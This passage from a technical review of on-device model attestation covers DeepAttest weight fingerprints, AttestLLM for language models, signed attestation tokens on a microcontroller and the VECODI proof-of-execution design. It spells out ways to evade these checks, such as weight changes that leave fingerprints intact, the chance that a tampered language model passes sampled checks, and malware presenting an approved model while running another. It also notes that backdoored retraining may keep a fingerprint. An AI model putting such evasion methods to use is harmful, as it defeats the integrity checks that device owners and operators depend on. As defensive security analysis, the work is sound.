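If the network on the device carries f₁, the seven measurements are −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1 and +1. The TEE recovers c₁ with no errors and lets the network run. If the owner instead copies over the network made for device 6, whose code is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the first, second, third and seventh bits are wrong. The TEE can reject this network at the first bit, because it can compute each bit separately and stop at a mismatch. It can also load the weights in pieces, so the marked layer doesn't have to fit into secure memory all at once.

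### What starts a check

DeepAttest checks a neural network when the operating system reports a request to start it, when the operating system reports a change to the memory pages that hold it, and at fixed intervals set by a secure timer. The start-up check is meant to catch changes to stored weights, and the other two are meant to catch changes while the network runs.

Chen and colleagues consider three levels of trust in the operating system. In the best case, it is trustworthy and can lock the network's memory during a check. In the middle case, it can't lock the memory but accurately reports changes. In the worst case, an intruder has corrupted it, and DeepAttest can rely only on the timer. The 2023 article acknowledges that an attacker might manipulate the timer too, and that slowing it would make checks less frequent.

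Even with a reliable timer, an attacker who controls the operating system can show the TEE an authorised network while running another one, or ignore the order to stop. DeepAttest's protection is therefore much more convincing against an attacker who can only tamper with the network's memory.

### The measurements

Chen and colleagues tested four image classifiers: two small ones and two that recognise objects in ordinary photographs (VGG16 and MobileNet).

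| Network | Size | Marked weights | Accuracy before marking | Accuracy after marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CNN | 1.3 MB | 10.1% | 99.52% | 99.66% |
| CIFAR-WRN | 2.4 MB | 12.3% | 91.85% | 92.03% |
| VGG16 | 276.7 MB | 10.2% | 91.20% | 91.23% |
| MobileNet | 8.4 MB | 12.6% | 85.83% | 85.75% |

Embedding the fingerprint barely affected accuracy. With one check per 100 images, DeepAttest increased processing time by an average of 7.2% on a desktop processor with Intel SGX, a type of TEE, and 4.4% on a graphics processor. The graphics figure comes from a simulation because no graphics processor with a TEE was available at the time. Chen and colleagues name TrustZone as a possible platform but did not test it. The timings may not apply to TrustZone, since copying data into secure memory took most of the checking time for small networks.

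The overhead was lower for large networks because the check was small compared with their ordinary work. It was 0.7% for VGG16 and 1.9% for MobileNet on the Intel processor, whereas running whole networks inside the TEE made them about 12 times slower on average. But when a graphics processor ran the network and the Intel TEE did the checking, the overhead rose to 19.1% for VGG16 and 15.7% for MobileNet. A phone that runs its model on a separate accelerator could have a similar overhead.

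Checking once every 100 images also leaves a check-to-use gap of up to 100 images. Checking CIFAR-WRN every 800 images cut its overhead to 1.1% but lengthened the gap to up to 800 images.

### How much tampering a fingerprint misses

Since about 90% of the weights carry no mark, an attacker could try to change only those. To prevent this, DeepAttest shuffles the weights in memory, in an order the manufacturer chooses, so that the marked blocks lie scattered among the others. If λ is the fraction of blocks that carry marks, the chance that a gap between neighbouring marked blocks is at least s blocks long is

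P(X ≥ s) = e^(−λs).

In this model, that is also the chance that an attacker who overwrites s blocks in a row at a random place will miss every mark. For λ = 0.1 it works out as follows:

| Blocks overwritten | Chance of missing every mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 23 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.7% |

Spreading the changes over several places doesn't help or hurt the attacker. The paper's longer formula for k separate segments simplifies to e^(−λks), which depends only on the total number of changed blocks. Chen and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 so that someone who alters more than 4% of the memory succeeds at most one time in ten.

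A digest of the whole file would detect all of these changes. This matters most for small, well-chosen changes, which a fingerprint is most likely to miss. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) lists a separate check designed against targeted bit flips.

The formula also relies on the attacker not knowing the order of the blocks. But the network runs in ordinary memory, so ordinary software has to restore the weights to their original order before using them, and a system attacker can watch it do so. Huang and colleagues identify the same limit in schemes that hide a model's structure or weights, because the hidden parts have to be reassembled for every authorised inference. A patient owner may not need to watch, since they can change one block, see whether the device stops the network, and repeat until they know which blocks are safe to change.

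The averaging creates a more serious weakness. An attacker can add 0.2 to a weight in one filter and subtract 0.2 from the weight at the same position in another without changing the average. The network then computes something different, but w, Xw and the recovered code stay the same. In the example layer, 73,728 weights produce 576 averages, which leaves 73,152 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fingerprint. The attacker doesn't need the secret matrices, and can change every layer this way without knowing which one is marked.

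The paper's tests could not have exposed this. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the marked layer and found bit errors even at low noise levels. Random noise almost never cancels out across filters, but an attacker can choose changes that do. The results also don't apply to the other 90% of the weights, because the noise was added only to the marked layer.

The *DeepMarks* experiments, which used the same averaging, form of loss and threshold as DeepAttest, give another reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues retrained marked networks without the fingerprint term and could still read the codes well enough to identify every group of up to five customers who had averaged their copies together. This is useful for tracing leaks, but retraining is also a common way to insert a backdoor, so a backdoored network might keep its fingerprint. They also report that the codes survived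 the removal of 99.99% of the weights. That is hard to reconcile with the formula if the marked layer lost the same proportion of its weights, because Xw would shrink towards zero and the 1s would fall below the threshold. The retraining result is therefore the better evidence.

### Fingerprint or digest

Unlike a reference digest, a fingerprint must stay secret, because anyone who learns the code and the matrices can train a network of their choice to carry it. According to the 2023 article, a side-channel attack on the TEE could leak the fingerprint and make forgery easier. The location of the marks may also leak. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes an earlier scheme whose marks are easy to detect from the statistics of the weights, and classifies DeepMarks as a variant of that scheme.

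Fingerprints are also weak against rollback. Each code is tied to a device rather than a version of the network, so an older network for the same device still passes unless the manufacturer has since replaced the secrets in the TEE.

A fingerprint check can also reject a harmless change. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that add dummy neurons to a network without changing what it computes. Software that looks for a mark at fixed positions in the weights then fails to find it. The repair method removed the dummy neurons and restored the marks in all the paper's tests, but it has to analyse the whole network, which is demanding for a quick check in a TEE. A digest would also reject such a network, but it is only meant to identify a file. A fingerprint identifies neither the file nor the network's behaviour,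 because different networks can have the same fingerprint and equivalent networks can have different ones.

In return, DeepAttest mainly reduces the amount of data the TEE has to read. For VGG16, it copies 28.3 MB into the TEE instead of 276.7 MB. But the TEE could hash the same 28.3 MB and detect every change in it, including changes that cancel out in the averages, without retraining or secret matrices. Chen and colleagues did not compare DeepAttest with hashing the same data.

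Gao and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a mark to a hash: the person checking may be unable to hash the model directly, and a harmless edit, such as a changed comment in the file, shouldn't count as tampering. Neither reason applies to DeepAttest, because its TEE can read the weights and could hash them without the rest of the file. Some marks in Gao and colleagues' survey are meant to break when anyone alters the model, which suits tamper detection better. One hides a SHA-256 digest in the weights. Another shows which block of weights changed, but Gao and colleagues note that it misses some tampering.

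### AttestLLM: fingerprints for language models

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models on Arm devices. Farinaz Koushanfar worked on both systems. The attacker is now a reseller, or someone else in the supply chain, who replaces the manufacturer's model with another. Zhang and colleagues say that DeepAttest requires training networks from scratch, but the 2019 paper describes further training of networks that are already trained.

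AttestLLM puts its marks in each layer's output instead of in averaged weights. The manufacturer runs a secret set of 64 text samples through the model and saves each layer's inputs. It then adjusts each layer so that the layer's output for those inputs, multiplied by a secret matrix, gives a code of about 20 bits. The device can test any layer separately by feeding it a saved input and reading the code from the output. Adding to some weights and subtracting from others, as in the attack on DeepAttest's averages, would generally change that output.

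Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits disturbs these codes, so the manufacturer marks the model both before and after rounding. In a test on the smallest Llama 3 model, marking only before rounding left two of the 16 layers unable to pass.

The checks run in an enclave with 512 MB of memory, because TrustZone typically offers only 10 to 32 MB. The enclave is a virtual machine. A hypervisor, which is software that runs beneath the operating system, isolates it from Android. Each time the model generates 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the enclave tests a few randomly chosen layers.

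Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an eight-core Arm processor. Every marked model passed and every unmarked one failed. The checks made generation 9.3% slower on average for 4-bit models and 8.3% slower for 8-bit models. Running the whole model in secure memory, one segment at a time, made generation 473% slower for 4-bit models and 626% slower for 8-bit models.

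Random sampling means that a tampered model can get through by luck. If an attacker alters t of a model's M layers and each check tests k of them, the chance of escaping r checks is

(C(M − t, k) / C(M, k))^r,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zhang and colleagues take a model with 36 layers, four of them altered, and test four layers at a time. The attacker escapes one check with a probability of 61%, and all ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation with a probability of 0.7%. The formula is less reassuring if the attacker alters only one layer. The chance of escaping one check is then 32/36, or 89%, and the chance of escaping all ten is 31%. For the 28-layer Llama model in the experiments, where each check tests two layers, it is 48%.

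Zhang and colleagues ran a more realistic test than DeepAttest's, which used random noise. They retrained four of the 32 layers of a Llama model on toxic conversations, and all four failed the check. But they did not try to preserve the marks during retraining, so the result is weaker evidence that the check would catch an attacker who knows how the system works.

AttestLLM assumes that the operating system has not been compromised, which excludes the system attacker. The hypervisor also watches the model's memory pages and blocks the model if any of them change. If that monitoring works, a single digest computed as the model loads would show which model is running until it is unloaded. If it doesn't, the enclave could store a digest for each layer and check the layers it samples against them. For 36 layers, the digests take up 1,152 bytes. The odds of sampling an altered layer would be the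 same as with marks, but the check would detect any change to a sampled layer. Zhang and colleagues compared AttestLLM only with running the model in secure memory, so their measurements don't show whether checking marks uses fewer resources than checking digests.

### Control over which models may run

A manufacturer can get the control that DeepAttest offers by signing an ordinary digest of the model together with the device's serial number and a version number, which guards against rollback. This leaves the model exactly as its developer tested it.

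The comparison still has to run in a protected environment. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that ties Android apps to their models and verifies the models' hashes when an app starts. It added 449 milliseconds to start-up on average and worked on 37 of 43 apps. A hash is a stronger test than DeepAttest's fingerprint, but MMGuard runs in the app's own code, which an attacker can rewrite.

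The restriction can also be reversed, so that a model runs properly only on approved hardware. *LLA* (2025) describes a method that alters a model's parameters according to a secret key held in an AI accelerator, so that the model performs badly with the wrong key. This protects the model's owner from theft but doesn't stop the accelerator from running other models.

Similar ideas now appear in proposals for governing the large chips that train and run advanced AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that need a licence to operate, and suggests that future licences could cover only specific model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that run a job only with a valid signature from a verifier. It estimates that this is two to five years away and warns that the restriction could be very hard to make robust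 on existing hardware. These proposals face DeepAttest's hardest problem on a larger scale, because the chip's owner may have the most reason to defeat the check.

Whoever holds the signing key also decides which models the device's owner may use. A heart monitor that rejects an intruder's model would also reject a better one that the hospital chose, even if the manufacturer had gone out of business and nobody was left to sign it.

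## A signed model report from a microcontroller

DeepAttest and AttestLLM check only parts of a network because reading all of it inside a TEE takes too long. Models for microcontrollers are often small enough to hash whole. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (Baciu, Braeken and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that hashes the whole model and sends the hash to a remote party in a signed report. The prototype runs on an STM32H573, a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics with TrustZone-M, 2 MB of flash memory and 640 kB of working memory.

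The prototype's test models detect unusual machine sounds, so a sensor bolted to a factory pump is a good example. Before acting on the sensor's warnings, the company that maintains the pump wants to know that the sensor is genuine and has the approved model. The sensor replies with two signed messages. The platform token describes the chip and its software, and the model token describes the model.

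### The token format and the three roles

Both messages are Entity Attestation Tokens (EATs). An EAT is a list of claims, each with a label and a value. The list is protected so that any change can be detected, usually with a signature. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines general claims such as a serial number, a software version and a challenge.

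The sensor is the *attester*, which produces the evidence for the verifier. The maintenance company is the *relying party*, which uses the verifier's verdict to decide whether to act on the sensor's warnings. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party, but with a separate verifier the maintenance company doesn't have to keep reference digests for every manufacturer's firmware.

A poorly protected device can also issue a valid EAT. Lundblade and colleagues define a message format but don't require any particular level of security from the attester, so the verifier has to find out how each type of device produces its claims.

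The platform token uses a format from Arm. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) explains how a device makes such a token. During start-up, the bootloader hashes each piece of software and stores the digests in secure memory. Later, a service in the secure world reads the digests, adds the verifier's challenge and signs the result. The prototype's platform token covers the second-stage bootloader, the secure-world software and the normal-world application. The test models were compiled into the application, so the application's digest already covers them as they were at start-up.

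The model token adds a hash that the device can compute after start-up. It also identifies the model separately, so a verifier can recognise the same model in several versions of the application. According to Baciu and colleagues, having two tokens is also practical because the chip's vendor usually supplies the software that makes the platform token, and developers are not meant to modify that software.

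The sensor signs the platform token with a key from the chip's manufacturer and the model token with a key from the device's manufacturer or another company. The model token includes a SHA-256 hash of the platform token, so an attacker can't combine an existing model token with another sensor's platform token. But if all the sensors shared one model-signing key, an attacker who could use it on one sensor could sign a new model token for another sensor's platform token.

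### What the model token contains

| Claims | Contents | Who supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A 32-byte value that prevents replay | The verifier, for each request |
| Identity | Model name, version and publisher | The developer, in advance |
| Model hash | H(w ‖ nonce), where w is the model and the nonce is a number for one use | The device |
| Public key | The hash of a public key | The device |
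| Training | Name and identifier of the data set, date of the last update | The developer, in advance |
| Performance | Accuracy, memory use, inference time | The developer, in advance |
| Format | Input and output shapes, quantisation, software framework | The developer, in advance |
| Architecture (optional) | Each layer and its settings | The developer, in advance |

The developer prepares most of the token on another computer during training, and the sensor fills in the rest. If the token lists an accuracy of 95%, that figure comes from the developer, and the sensor has not tested it. Lundblade and colleagues use one type of claim for a software maker's descriptions and another for the device's measurements. The model token mixes the two under one signature, so a reader could easily mistake a description for a measurement.

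The device copies the architecture claim in its report from the developer's template. This does little harm for an ordinary model, because the device also hashes the whole model file, including the layer settings, so a verifier that recognises the hash also knows the architecture. It matters more in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back the changed weights. Each device then has different weights, so the server has no reference hash to compare with the device's. The server can still check the architecture claim, but it is only checking what the device copied from the template.

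The public key claim has two meanings. An earlier version of the paper, *Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* (2024), defines it as the key for secure model updates. The list of claims in the published version defines it as the relying party's key, so that one relying party cannot present a token made for another. But the published description of the software still refers to the update key. A verifier has to know which key a device reports, because only the update key would show who can approve the next model.

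### Standards for model claims

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the EAT format as a proposed standard in April 2025. Arm's platform token followed in June as an informational document rather than a standard. The prototype uses private claim numbers from an earlier draft of Arm's token, which the published version replaces with registered ones. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend that verifiers accept both versions while devices upgrade.

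Claims about models are not yet standardized. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes some, including a model hash, an architecture digest and an identifier for the training data. It is an individual draft from February 2026 with no formal standing, and was due to expire on 27 August 2026 unless renewed.

The draft also reuses numbers from the private range that Arm's format has just stopped using. In an old platform token, −75001 identifies the caller's identity, but in the draft it identifies the model hash. The prototype assigns its architecture claims numbers from −75000 downwards, so they overlap with both. A verifier must therefore determine which format a token follows before interpreting any of its numbers.

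The IETF working group's document list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, includes an early 2026 draft of a format for delivering reference values to verifiers. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to attest keys, which could help a verifier judge the separate key that signs the model token.

### Who may request a token

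Before it makes the tokens, the sensor checks whether the requester knows a value derived from the model:

1. At start-up, the chip generates a random boot seed. Anyone who receives a platform token can read the seed, so the sensor combines it with a secret device key to derive a nonce.
2. The maintenance company sends a request with its public key.
3. The sensor encrypts the nonce with that key and returns it.
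4. The company decrypts the nonce and replies with r = H(nonce ‖ H(w)G).
5. The sensor calculates the same value from a copy of H(w)G in secure storage. If the two differ, it stops. If they match, it makes the tokens.

The sensor adds one to the nonce for each request, so an old reply won't work again.

G is a fixed, public point on the elliptic curve secp256k1, where two points can be added to get a third. To find H(w)G, the developer treats the digest H(w) as a whole number and adds together that many copies of G. Repeated doubling makes this quick. The calculation is one-way, like a hash, because there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the point. Anyone with the same model gets the same point.

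### Whether this is a zero-knowledge proof

Baciu and colleagues call the company's reply a zero-knowledge proof over the hash of the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof of this sort, one party convinces another that it knows a secret and reveals nothing else about it. Schnorr's protocol, a standard example, works for a secret number x when the checker knows the point P = xG. The prover picks a random number k and sends R = kG. The checker sends a random number c. The prover answers with s = k + cx, and the checker confirms that

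sG = R + cP.

A prover who does not know x has no practical way to find the right s for an unpredictable c. Because k is random and secret, s does not reveal x.

The prototype's reply needs only the point H(w)G, so anyone who has that point can calculate r as easily as the developer can, even without the model or its digest. The point therefore works as a shared password, and "challenge and response" would be a more accurate name for the scheme. Multiplying by G adds little, because the sensor could store a second hash of H(w) and use that instead.

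The reply could also reveal which model the sensor runs. In the 2024 version, the sensor sent the nonce unencrypted, so an eavesdropper with a list of candidate models could calculate the reply for each and see which one matched. Encrypting the nonce stops this, but anyone who can send requests can still test a guess by seeing whether the sensor accepts it.

The point is a weak password because it is the same for every sensor with the same model, and anyone can calculate it for a public model. An attacker can also pass the check without knowing the point, by intercepting the company's request and substituting their own public key. The sensor encrypts the nonce for the attacker, who decrypts it, encrypts it again for the company and forwards the company's reply. The sensor then issues a token for the attacker's key. If the token includes a hash of the requester's key, the company can tell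 that the token was not made for it. Including the public key in the calculation of r would prevent the attack.

These weaknesses don't let anyone forge a token, but they matter because the check is meant to stop strangers from keeping the sensor busy with requests. Baciu and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of requests for this purpose. The check provides no evidence about the model on the sensor, because the sensor compares the reply with a stored value without reading the weights.

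### Secure storage and hashing

The sensor keeps H(w)G and its keys in an encrypted file system in the chip's internal flash. Only the core of the secure-world software, which STMicroelectronics calls the Secure Manager, can decrypt the file system. Later boot stages can't read the secure storage of earlier ones, so a bug in the application doesn't directly expose the bootloader's keys.

The manufacturer fills this storage before the sensor leaves the factory. A model update arrives later as a new firmware image, which the bootloader verifies at the next restart. Someone must then also replace the stored H(w)G, or the sensor will reject a company that replies with the new model's value.

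To make a model token, the application passes the model to the secure world through a 16 kB shared buffer, 12 kB at a time. The largest 8-bit test model takes 22 pieces. The device then puts the model's hash into the prepared token and signs the token with a key held in the secure world.

Because the hash includes a nonce, the verifier must hash its own copy of the model with the same nonce instead of using a fixed reference digest. The nonce comes after the model and SHA-256 processes its input in order, so the verifier can save the state of the calculation at the end of the model, about 100 bytes, and continue from there for each new nonce instead of rehashing the model. Malware on the sensor could do the same, but putting the nonce before the model would prevent this.

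### Size and speed

The secure-world software takes up 360 kB of flash and 140 kB of working memory. The application needs another 358 kB of flash, mostly for TensorFlow Lite Micro. This leaves 1,281.8 kB for a model if the flash holds one copy of the firmware.

Updates need a second slot to hold the new firmware until it is verified. Baciu and colleagues halve the remaining space to get a limit of 640.9 kB, but they overlook that each slot also needs a copy of the application. With two copies of the application, the limit is about 462 kB. If the secure-world software also needs a second copy in the same flash, the limit falls to about 282 kB.

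The test models are autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce normal sounds and so reproduce unusual ones less accurately. They differ in the number of units per layer and in whether their weights are rounded to 8 bits.

| Model | Model size | Whole application image | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 units, 8-bit | 57.6 kB | 415.8 kB | 51.25 ms |
| 32 units, full precision | 198.3 kB | 556.5 kB | 50.82 ms |
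| 64 units, 8-bit | 120.0 kB | 478.2 kB | 51.25 ms |
| 64 units, full precision | 438.9 kB | 797.1 kB | 52.63 ms |
| 128 units, 8-bit | 257.7 kB | 615.9 kB | 51.69 ms |
| 128 units, full precision | 1,067.6 kB | 1,425.8 kB | 53.06 ms |

All six models fit with one slot. With two slots, the largest does not fit, and the 439 kB model fits only if the secure-world software does not need a second copy.

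The largest image is about 1,010 kB bigger than the smallest but takes only 1.8 ms longer to start, a surprisingly small difference. It would mean processing more than two bytes per clock cycle, whereas a SHA-256 circuit that completes one of the function's 64 rounds per cycle processes only one byte per cycle. The reported times may therefore exclude part of the image verification.

The platform token is 547 bytes long and takes about 15.2 ms to make. The model token's general claims add 537 bytes, and the sensor can produce both tokens in 27.8 ms. The 27.8 ms figure applies when the sensor uses a model hash that the manufacturer stored in advance, so the sensor doesn't read the model.

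Making the tokens with a fresh hash and the architecture claims takes up to six times as long as an inference. Baciu and colleagues assume 15 to 20 ms for an inference, based on tests with a different board, so the slowest case is roughly 90 to 120 ms. That is acceptable for an occasional check but would be a long delay before every inference. The 8-bit models are about a quarter of the size of the others, but hashing them was only 31% faster on average, so much of the hashing time seems not to depend on model size.

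Describing the architecture also makes the model token much longer. For the autoencoder, it grows to 9,468 bytes with text labels or 4,218 bytes with numbered ones. For MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, it would be about 55 kB, nearly as large as the smallest autoencoder.

### If the application is compromised after start-up

If an attacker exploits a bug in the request-handling code to take over the application while the sensor is running, the platform token will still pass, because its digests date from start-up. Tschofenig and colleagues exclude later measurements from the scope of their format.

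The model token will also pass verification, because the secure world correctly hashes whatever bytes the application supplies. Malware can therefore send the approved model through the shared buffer while running a different one. The prototype has about 470 kB of spare working memory, enough for a second model as large as the biggest 8-bit one.

Malware may not even have to send the model. The application handles the requests, and developers can't alter the Secure Manager because STMicroelectronics supplies it encrypted. The application therefore probably assembles the model token itself and uses the secure world only for hashing and signing. If so, malware could insert a hash it calculated itself and get a valid signature for it.

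In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the sensor's application is part of both the environment that collects claims and the environment those claims describe, so it partly attests to itself.

Baciu and colleagues' security analysis covers attackers who listen to or alter messages, but not malware on the device or physical attacks such as glitching. They say that computing the hash on the device ensures that nobody has tampered with the model while the device was running. This is true only if the application itself is uncompromised, for example when a fault has corrupted the weights but not the code. A passed check therefore shows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware and that software on it later obtained a signature for the expected model hash, but not that the sensor is using that model.

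A stronger design would have a secure-world service read the model directly from flash, build the token, and sign it with a key that the application cannot use. TrustZone allows this, but the developer would need secure-world software that they can modify. One option is the open-source Trusted Firmware-M, which Baciu and colleagues describe as more customisable but harder to integrate. The platform token could also help, because it records whether the request for it came from the normal world or the secure world. A verifier could accept only tokens requested from the secure world, since malware in the application cannot imitate such a request.

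Even then, nothing would tie the sensor's output to the approved model, as with the heart monitor's "rhythm normal" message. To link the two, the report also has to cover the inference. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties a model's identity to hashes of its input and output.

With the existing prototype, the maintenance company could request a sensor restart before each important check. The secure world creates a new boot seed at every start, so the platform token would show whether the sensor had restarted. A restart takes about 50 ms and removes malware that exists only in working memory. Secure boot should reject an altered application in flash. The attacker could use the same bug to break in again, but would have to do so after every restart. The 2025 version of Arm's format makes the boot seed optional, so a company using this method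 has to choose sensors that include it.

The verifier should also check the debugging state. The paper's sample platform token reports a state that permits debugging outside the chip's root of trust, the core software and hardware that everything else relies on. That is normal for a development board, and Tschofenig and colleagues allow verifiers to trust a platform token in this state because the root of trust is still protected. But the model is outside the root of trust, so someone with a debugger might be able to replace the model on a running sensor. For a sensor in a factory, the verifier should accept only the "secured" state.

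## VECODI: tying the check to the inference that follows

The factory sensor's report can pass even if malware runs a different model or invents the result. VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues presented in June 2026, addresses this problem on small chips with TrustZone-M. The secure world checks the model, locks it in memory, starts the inference and signs the result. If a heart monitor sends "rhythm normal" with a valid VECODI signature, the clinic can conclude that the approved code and model produced the message, provided that several assumptions hold, some of them demanding.

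### Proof of execution

This kind of signature, called a proof of execution, is evidence that particular code ran from start to finish on a particular device and produced a particular output. In *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) describe what they believe is the first design to produce such proofs on cheap microcontrollers.

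An earlier system, SMART, measured the code and then jumped to its first instruction. This showed that the code started, but malware could still interrupt it and prevent it from finishing. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues instead run the code and then measure it, while extra circuits monitor for interference. On a small Texas Instruments chip, these circuits added about 2% more registers and 12% more logic.

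VECODI needs no extra circuits because it uses the TrustZone hardware already on the chip. It measures the model before running it, so it has to prevent the model from being changed between the two steps.

### Why the model runs outside the secure world

Partly for lack of space, Kiri and colleagues rejected the obvious design of putting the model and all the inference code in the secure world. Their NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board has 256 KB of working memory, of which the secure world gets 64 KB. To keep the model secret, the device would have to store it encrypted in flash and decrypt it into secure memory, but their test model, a small image classifier, takes up 76.375 KB and doesn't fit.

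The second objection is more fundamental, because a designer could address the first by giving the secure world a larger share of the memory. The secure world would also have to contain the sensor driver and the library that runs the model. A bug in either could expose the attestation key, and every new sensor or type of model would change the code that protects the key.

A common compromise is to split the model, keeping the most sensitive layers in the secure world and the rest outside. This saves memory, but the secure world still needs the inference library, and the processor has to switch between worlds during each inference.

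Leaving everything unprotected in the normal world is no better. *SoK: Where's the "up"?!* (2024), a survey of security on Arm microcontrollers, examined 1,797 firmware samples and found only 10 that ran any code with reduced privileges. In the others, a bug anywhere could compromise the whole system.

VECODI therefore runs the inference in a third environment, called Shangri-La. It occupies normal-world memory, but the secure world controls when other software can reach that memory. The inference code can't reach the secure world, so a bug in the code doesn't expose the keys there.

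### Locking and unlocking the model

Suppose a manufacturer supplies a heart monitor and its model, and a clinic requests and verifies the results. The manufacturer encrypts any secret layers and places the inference code and the model in ordinary flash. It then uses an operation called Provision to store the expected hash, the decryption key and its own public key in the secure world. At this stage the normal world can still read and overwrite the code and the model.

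A second operation, Authorize, records which user may request inferences and how many. The limit is mainly meant to stop someone from copying the model by sending it thousands of queries.

When the clinic starts a session, the monitor's ordinary software calls Create. The secure world hashes the code and the model, compares the result with the stored hash, and stops if they differ. If they match, it locks the memory and decrypts the secret layers into a locked area.

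The lock uses a hardware list of memory regions, and only the secure world can change the list. Any address the list doesn't mark as open to the normal world is secure by default. At start-up, one entry covers all the ordinary working memory and another covers all the ordinary flash. Create replaces each with two smaller entries, leaving a hole between them where the code or the model is. If ordinary software tries to read or write inside a hole, the hardware raises a fault.

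To run the model, the clinic sends a signed request containing a number higher than the last one used. Execute checks the signature, the number and the usage limit, then turns off interrupts, opens the locked memory and jumps to the start of the inference code. The chip has only one processor core, so no other software can run until the inference code finishes. Control then returns to the secure world, which erases the code's temporary data, locks the memory again and turns interrupts back on. It signs the result if the clinic asked for a proof.

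Destroy ends the session. It erases the decrypted layers and returns the memory to the normal world.

| Stage | Access for ordinary software | Access for the inference code |
|---|---|---|
| Before Create | Can read and write the code and model, with secret layers encrypted | Not running |
| Between Create and Execute | None | Not running |
| During Execute | Not running | Can read and write its own memory and other normal-world memory |
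| After Destroy | Can read and write the code and model, with decrypted layers erased | Not running |

The secure world can read and write all of this memory throughout.

### How well the lock closes the gap

This nearly eliminates the check-to-use gap for attacks from ordinary software. A system attacker can replace the model before Create, but then the hash won't match. After Create, the attacker can't reach the model while it is locked or run any code while it is open.

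However, the published pseudocode for Create hashes the code and model before locking them, which leaves a small gap. The pseudocode also shows no step that turns off interrupts during Create. On these chips, an ordinary interrupt can pause secure code, so malware might be able to change the model between the hash and the lock. Locking the memory before hashing it would prevent this.

Direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor, is a larger concern. Malware could set up a copy into the model's memory and leave it running when Execute begins. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) makes protection from DMA a condition of a valid proof of execution. Kiri and colleagues block such copies while the model's memory is locked, but their pseudocode for Execute marks that memory as ordinary again. The pseudocode has no step for stopping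 transfers already under way, so an implementer would need to add one.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the hash covers. Its description of Provision includes the encrypted layers, while its security analysis mentions only the code and the public layers. The hash should cover all three, since malware could otherwise alter the encrypted layers unnoticed.

Execute does not hash the model again. The lock keeps other software out, but the inference code can write to its own memory. If a bug lets one unusual input overwrite some weights, later inferences in the session will use the damaged model and still get valid signatures. A memory fault in the locked region would also go unnoticed. Calling Destroy and Create before an important inference would reload and recheck the model, but would add about 79 ms.

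### What the clinic can conclude

The proof has the form

proof = Sign(k, F ‖ u ‖ d ‖ in ‖ out ‖ p),

where k is the device's private key, F the inference code, u the number of the request, d the model's identifier, in the settings sent with the request, out the result and p the manufacturer's public key. The clinic checks the signature and compares each value with the one it expects. Malware can't attach an old proof to a new request because u would be wrong.

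This list doesn't include the electrocardiogram. The inference code reads the sensor directly, so malware can't feed it a recording of a healthy patient, and the clinic can verify the result without receiving the patient's raw data. This works only if the code also sets up the sensor correctly, because malware may have changed the sensor's settings beforehand. A proof also can't show that the electrodes were on the right patient.

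Malware can still skip the call to Execute, so the clinic has to treat a missing proof as a fault. A proof also does not help a nurse who relies on the monitor's own screen or buzzer if ordinary software controls them. Because the inference code can access the hardware directly, the manufacturer could have that code sound the alarm.

### Counting the trusted code

Kiri and colleagues compare VECODI with a baseline that runs everything in the secure world. The baseline adds 34,865 lines of trusted code, nearly all of it from the inference library. VECODI adds 1,523 lines, about 96% fewer, with 576 for Create, 451 for Execute, 264 for Authorize and 232 for Destroy. These lines stay the same whichever model or sensor the device uses.

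Both totals leave out Trusted Firmware-M, the secure-world software that VECODI extends. Oliveira, Gomes and Pinto (2021), in *uTango*, counted about 33,000 lines in an earlier version for the same board. Adding those lines would bring the secure world to roughly 34,500 lines under VECODI and 68,000 under the baseline, so VECODI's would be about half the size. *uTango* also shows that a smaller foundation is possible. It creates several isolated environments by changing the TrustZone memory settings as it runs, and its trusted code takes up about 4.3 KB.

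The size of the trusted computing base also depends on the claim. It includes the inference code if the claim is that "rhythm normal" is the model's true output, because a bug in that code could produce a wrong answer with a valid signature. VECODI prevents such a bug from exposing the signing key, so the inference code can be excluded if the claim is only that malware can't steal the key. To rely on the result, the clinic still has to trust the inference library and the sensor driver.

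Kiri and colleagues assume that the secure world has no bugs, which Trusted Firmware-M's record makes doubtful. TrustedFirmware-M's *Security Advisories* lists nine flaws, and the project disclosed a tenth in July 2026. According to TrustedFirmware-M's *Advisory TFMV-10* (2026), the secure world accepted memory addresses from ordinary software without checking them, and later read from and wrote to them. The flaw affects only two chip families, neither of which includes the heart monitor's chip, but on those chips it could let malware corrupt secure memory. A similar flaw on the heart monitor's chip could let malware unlock the model or overwrite its stored hash.

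### What the 0.07% overhead leaves out

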